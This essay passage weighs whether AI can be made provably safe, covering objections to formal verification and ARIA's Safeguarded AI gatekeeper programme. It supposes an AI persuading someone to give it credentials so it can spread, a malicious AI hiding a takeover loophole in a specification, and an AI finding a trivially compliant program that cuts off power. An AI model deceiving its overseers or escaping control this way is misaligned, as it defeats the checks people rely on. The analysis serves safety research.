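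For the transformer, the optimist can reasonably reply that a proof needs only a load the transformer can safely carry, not the chemistry of its insulating oil. When the data is uncertain, the checker can keep the system safe by assuming the worst case, though this makes the system less useful. If the meters might be wrong by 0.2 MW, for example, the checker has to assume that the homes use 7.7 MW, and it can approve only 278 cars instead of 300. But this works because electrical loads are simple to add up and the safe load is known. Dickson's objection still holds for the effects of a new molecule or a political speech, where nobody knows how wide a range of error to allow for.

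*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's theories are already accurate in some domains, and that the specification can require the machine to stay within those domains. A revision of quantum gravity, for example, is unlikely to affect a transformer. I think this reply succeeds, and that gaps in what people know about each other are a much bigger worry than gaps in fundamental physics.

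### Doubting proof without giving up on control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have both worked on machines that prove their successors safe, but the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they are not demanding provably safe AI. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the site, describes a proof that a superintelligence will be good as "probably not possible even in principle". Any such proof could fail because people might be wrong about how the real world works. The page quotes Einstein's remark that mathematical laws are not certain as far as they refer to reality, and gives the example of the memory attack that threatens seL4.

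This is Fetzer's objection again, and Barwise's answer that people can have good evidence for a model still applies. A limit of 0.010001 already allows for the chance that the model is wrong, so the objection doesn't refute the numerical guarantees of Dalrymple and colleagues. It is a stronger objection to Tegmark and Omohundro, who write that the only information people can trust absolutely comes from mathematical proof. That may be true of a theorem, but people want to know how a chip or a drone will behave.

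Yudkowsky and Soares are deeply pessimistic about control. They worry that developers would grow a superintelligence with drives only loosely related to what its operators intended, which they think goes wrong by default. Their pessimism doesn't depend on proofs being unavailable, and they approve of society taking justified risks. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, where the quality of the seat belts doesn't matter. Their argument needs its own evidence, and both optimists and pessimists about proof could accept or reject it.

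*On Controllability of AI* gives the impossibility of proving AI safe as a reason that people can't control it. This argument assumes that people can control only what they can prove safe. Tegmark and Omohundro assume much the same when they call proof the only path to control, but they disagree with the paper about whether people can produce the proofs. Hatfield-Dodds rejects the assumption, because he wants to use verification as one of several methods and expects to deal with the remaining risks in other ways.

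Dalrymple's views have changed too. In his words, he was "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys". The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he has lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5 per cent. He now puts more of his hope in moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and in coalitions of aligned AI systems. He could be wrong about both, but he has evidently become more hopeful about AI without getting the proofs he wanted.

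### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple had a chance to try out his proposal as the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. ARIA described the original aim as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA divided the work into tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications.

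The programme also had the political aim of building a consensus that developers should release powerful AI only through gatekeepers, as his successor Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI*. Such a consensus would have helped make the optimist's fifth assumption true, that every machine able to take over has the safe design.

ARIA had set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, and had funded teams to prepare full proposals. By the end of 2025, it had cancelled that part of the programme and moved the money into the tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that AI had advanced so quickly that it made more sense to build tools for general AI systems than to pay for specialised ones.

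ARIA later dropped the second round of funding for physical applications too, but let first-round projects finish. One of those teams, which works on medicine supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. This work is useful preparation but still some way from a gatekeeper that safely runs a supply chain.

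ARIA says events have falsified its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

On 20 May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) invited proposals from teams that would build security-critical software and from a red team that would attack it. The builders must use AI to produce machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each building team and a further deadline of 31 October 2026. An updated version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* in late 2026 still did not announce the first-round winners. The programme is due to end in December 2027.

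This history supports the weak pessimist, who says that nobody will have the guarantee in time. It doesn't support the strong pessimist, because ARIA ran out of time and political support for a gatekeeper without discovering that one was impossible. The new goal is also much easier to specify. "Nobody can log in without valid credentials" is a clear requirement. Software that meets it would hinder a machine trying to spread to other computers, but the machine could still persuade somebody to give it valid credentials.

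### What AI-written proofs change

Ammann argues for the new plan on the grounds that AI can now write software much faster than anyone can verify it. Her example is an experiment in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs on its own. Estimates of how long this would take human engineers range from 2 to 17 weeks. At the seL4 team's pace of 300 verified lines per person-year, proving 16,000 lines correct would take about 53 person-years. AI would have to cut that labour by a factor of between 160 and 1,400 to bring it down to between 2 and 17 person-weeks. The factor would be smaller, but still large, if seL4's one-off research effort were excluded.

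There are good reasons to think that AI can help this much. A proof is a string of symbols, so finding one is a search, and the checker can be used to test reliably whether it has succeeded. Tegmark and Omohundro also point out that splitting a problem makes the search much smaller. If each step of a proof offers two choices, there are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-step proofs, but only about 2.1 million possibilities in total for two separate 20-step halves. An AI system that is good at guessing the halfway point therefore avoids nearly all of the search.

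AI systems have quickly become better at formal proof. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and that a Meta system proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. A November 2025 paper in *Nature* by Hubert and colleagues, which Ammann lists as background reading for the programme, described formal reasoning at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad. Vibecheck, an AI-built tool from the 2026 network verification competition, is further evidence.

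Software proofs, though, involve thousands of small facts about one program, whereas Olympiad problems take a few lines to state. Judging by ARIA's grants, proofs for serious software are not yet cheap. A grant of £2.5 million to £3.5 million, spread over the 25 person-years that seL4 took, would come to £100,000 to £140,000 per person-year, which might roughly cover an engineer's salary and overheads. So ARIA is offering each team roughly the budget of a second seL4, in the hope that AI will let them prove much more with it. The red team's attacks will be a good test of whether it does.

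AI could also extend proof to machines that nobody could verify by hand. Ammann's team hopes to use certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. A simple one works like the height of a marble in a bowl: if the height falls whenever the marble is away from the bottom, the marble must end up there. Britain's grid should run at 50 hertz, so the certificate could be *V* = *x*², where *x* is the actual frequency minus 50. If a controller halves *x* every second, *V* falls to a quarter of its value every second, and the frequency returns to 50. For a real grid controlled by a neural network, people could not write down a suitable *V*, but they might be able to train another network to find one. A checker would then only have to confirm that *V* always falls.

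None of this improves the specification. Suppose the town had asked only for the transformer's load to stay at or below 10 MW. A program that cut off every home would have a short, valid proof, and an AI system that looked for the easiest program to verify might well find it. People would notice the mistake at once if there were only two requirements, but they might miss a similar one among 2,000 requirements for a whole country's grid.

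Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people's trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. In the limit *b* + *a*, AI-written proofs can make *b* smaller and make it achievable for much larger systems. They do not reduce *a*, which could even grow if people approve specifications faster than they can think them through.

AI can help here too, by looking for cases in which two possible specifications give different answers. For example, it could show the engineers a case in which the transformer is safe but the town has no power, and ask whether that is what they meant. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this kind of help, and it would probably catch many mistakes. But people would have to rely on the AI system's honesty, which they don't have to do when it writes proofs. A malicious AI system that noticed that a specification permitted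 a takeover would have good reason not to mention it, and the checker would still approve its proofs.
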